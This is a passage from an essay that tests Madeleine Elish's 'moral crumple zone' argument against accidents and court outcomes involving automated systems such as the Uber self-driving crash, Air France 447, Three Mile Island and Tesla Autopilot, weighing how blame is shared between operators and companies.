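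In 2023, Philip Paxson's widow sued Google over his death, along with companies that she says were responsible for the collapsed bridge. The suit could test whether a map company is responsible for an error that a user had reported. No court appears to have ruled on Google's liability, and her claims remain allegations.

### Elish's "moral crumple zone"

Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". The term refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly protects the technology's reputation by taking the moral and legal blame when the system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. This can happen without anyone intending it.

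One of her two main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. This was a serious mistake, but the control room had no direct gauge of the cooling water, and the indirect readings misled them. Early headlines blamed "human error".

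The other is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled. The nose got so high that the computer rejected the reading and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The French inquiry described failures of equipment, training and crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

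Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a confusing handover causes an accident, the machine has not officially malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, however much of it a computer controls.

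Her examples are mostly about press coverage, and she says her subject is cultural blame rather than legal liability, but she suggests that public perceptions can influence official reports and courts. Disciplinary and legal outcomes therefore test an extension of her argument more than the argument itself.

### How well the outcomes fit

Vasquez's case fits Elish's claim best. Within days of the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Elish wrote about the case before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and events took the course she feared, with Vasquez convicted and Uber not. But the claim also requires that the operator had little control, and Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and, by the board's estimate, two to four seconds in which an attentive driver could have responded. It was also her decision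 whether to stream a programme, although Uber controlled the conditions that made inattention likely.

In the Vincennes case, leaked findings initially blamed the crew, and Time reported suspicions in Washington that the leak was meant to shield the Aegis system from criticism. A congressional aide said, "The Navy has to protect the Aegis." But the recordings did show that the computer had tracked the airliner correctly, and the Pentagon then defended both the crew and Aegis.

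Inquiries and courts do not always blame the operator alone. The Épinal court convicted senior staff, not the operators who had used the wrong setting. The Canadian analysis of Denise Melanson's chemotherapy overdose blamed neither of the nurses who had miscalculated the pump rate. In the Key Largo case, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but ordered Tesla to pay damages.

Elish herself discusses a counterexample, the Therac-25. Patients sued its manufacturer, and the press blamed a "Computer Mistake" in a 1986 headline. She suggests that the operators escaped blame partly because they could not have known about the malfunction, and partly because the accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry. The first reason is convincing, but the second explains less, because Vasquez pleaded guilty more than five years after the crash, long after the board had publicly criticized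 Uber.

The kind of court may explain these outcomes better than any tendency to protect technology. Criminal courts have mostly dealt with individuals, including the physicists and doctors in Panama and Épinal, who were not the staff closest to the patient. Companies have mostly faced civil claims. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and Tesla faces a large award. On this view, individuals risk prison and a criminal record while companies risk money, whether or not a machine is involved. That is still unfair to an operator who had little control, but changing how the public thinks about automation would not be enough to fix it.

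### The duties operators keep

Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer to society in the same way. Tiffany Brady, the prosecutor in Vasquez's case, told the judge that "the defendant had one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Vasquez's lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was "not a question of if but when".

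Both can be right. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal post, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. That would be a good defence for an operator who had been watching and reacted too slowly, or whose mind had wandered after 73 uneventful laps. Research on vigilance suggests that people can't prevent such lapses by trying harder, so punishment would probably do very little to deter them. But the threat of punishment can influence whether an operator picks up a phone, because that is a choice.

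The distinction between a choice and a mistake doesn't settle whether an operator was to blame. Vaught chose to use the override but unknowingly chose the wrong drug. The Panama physicists chose not to do a hand calculation, but they worked at an institute where two of them covered a 15-hour treatment day.

Companies also make choices, usually with more time to think than operators have. If choices deserve more blame than lapses, those made by Uber and Tesla deserve much of it. Uber decided to put one person in each car and rarely checked the videos. Tesla decided to let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, after the NTSB had asked the company not to.
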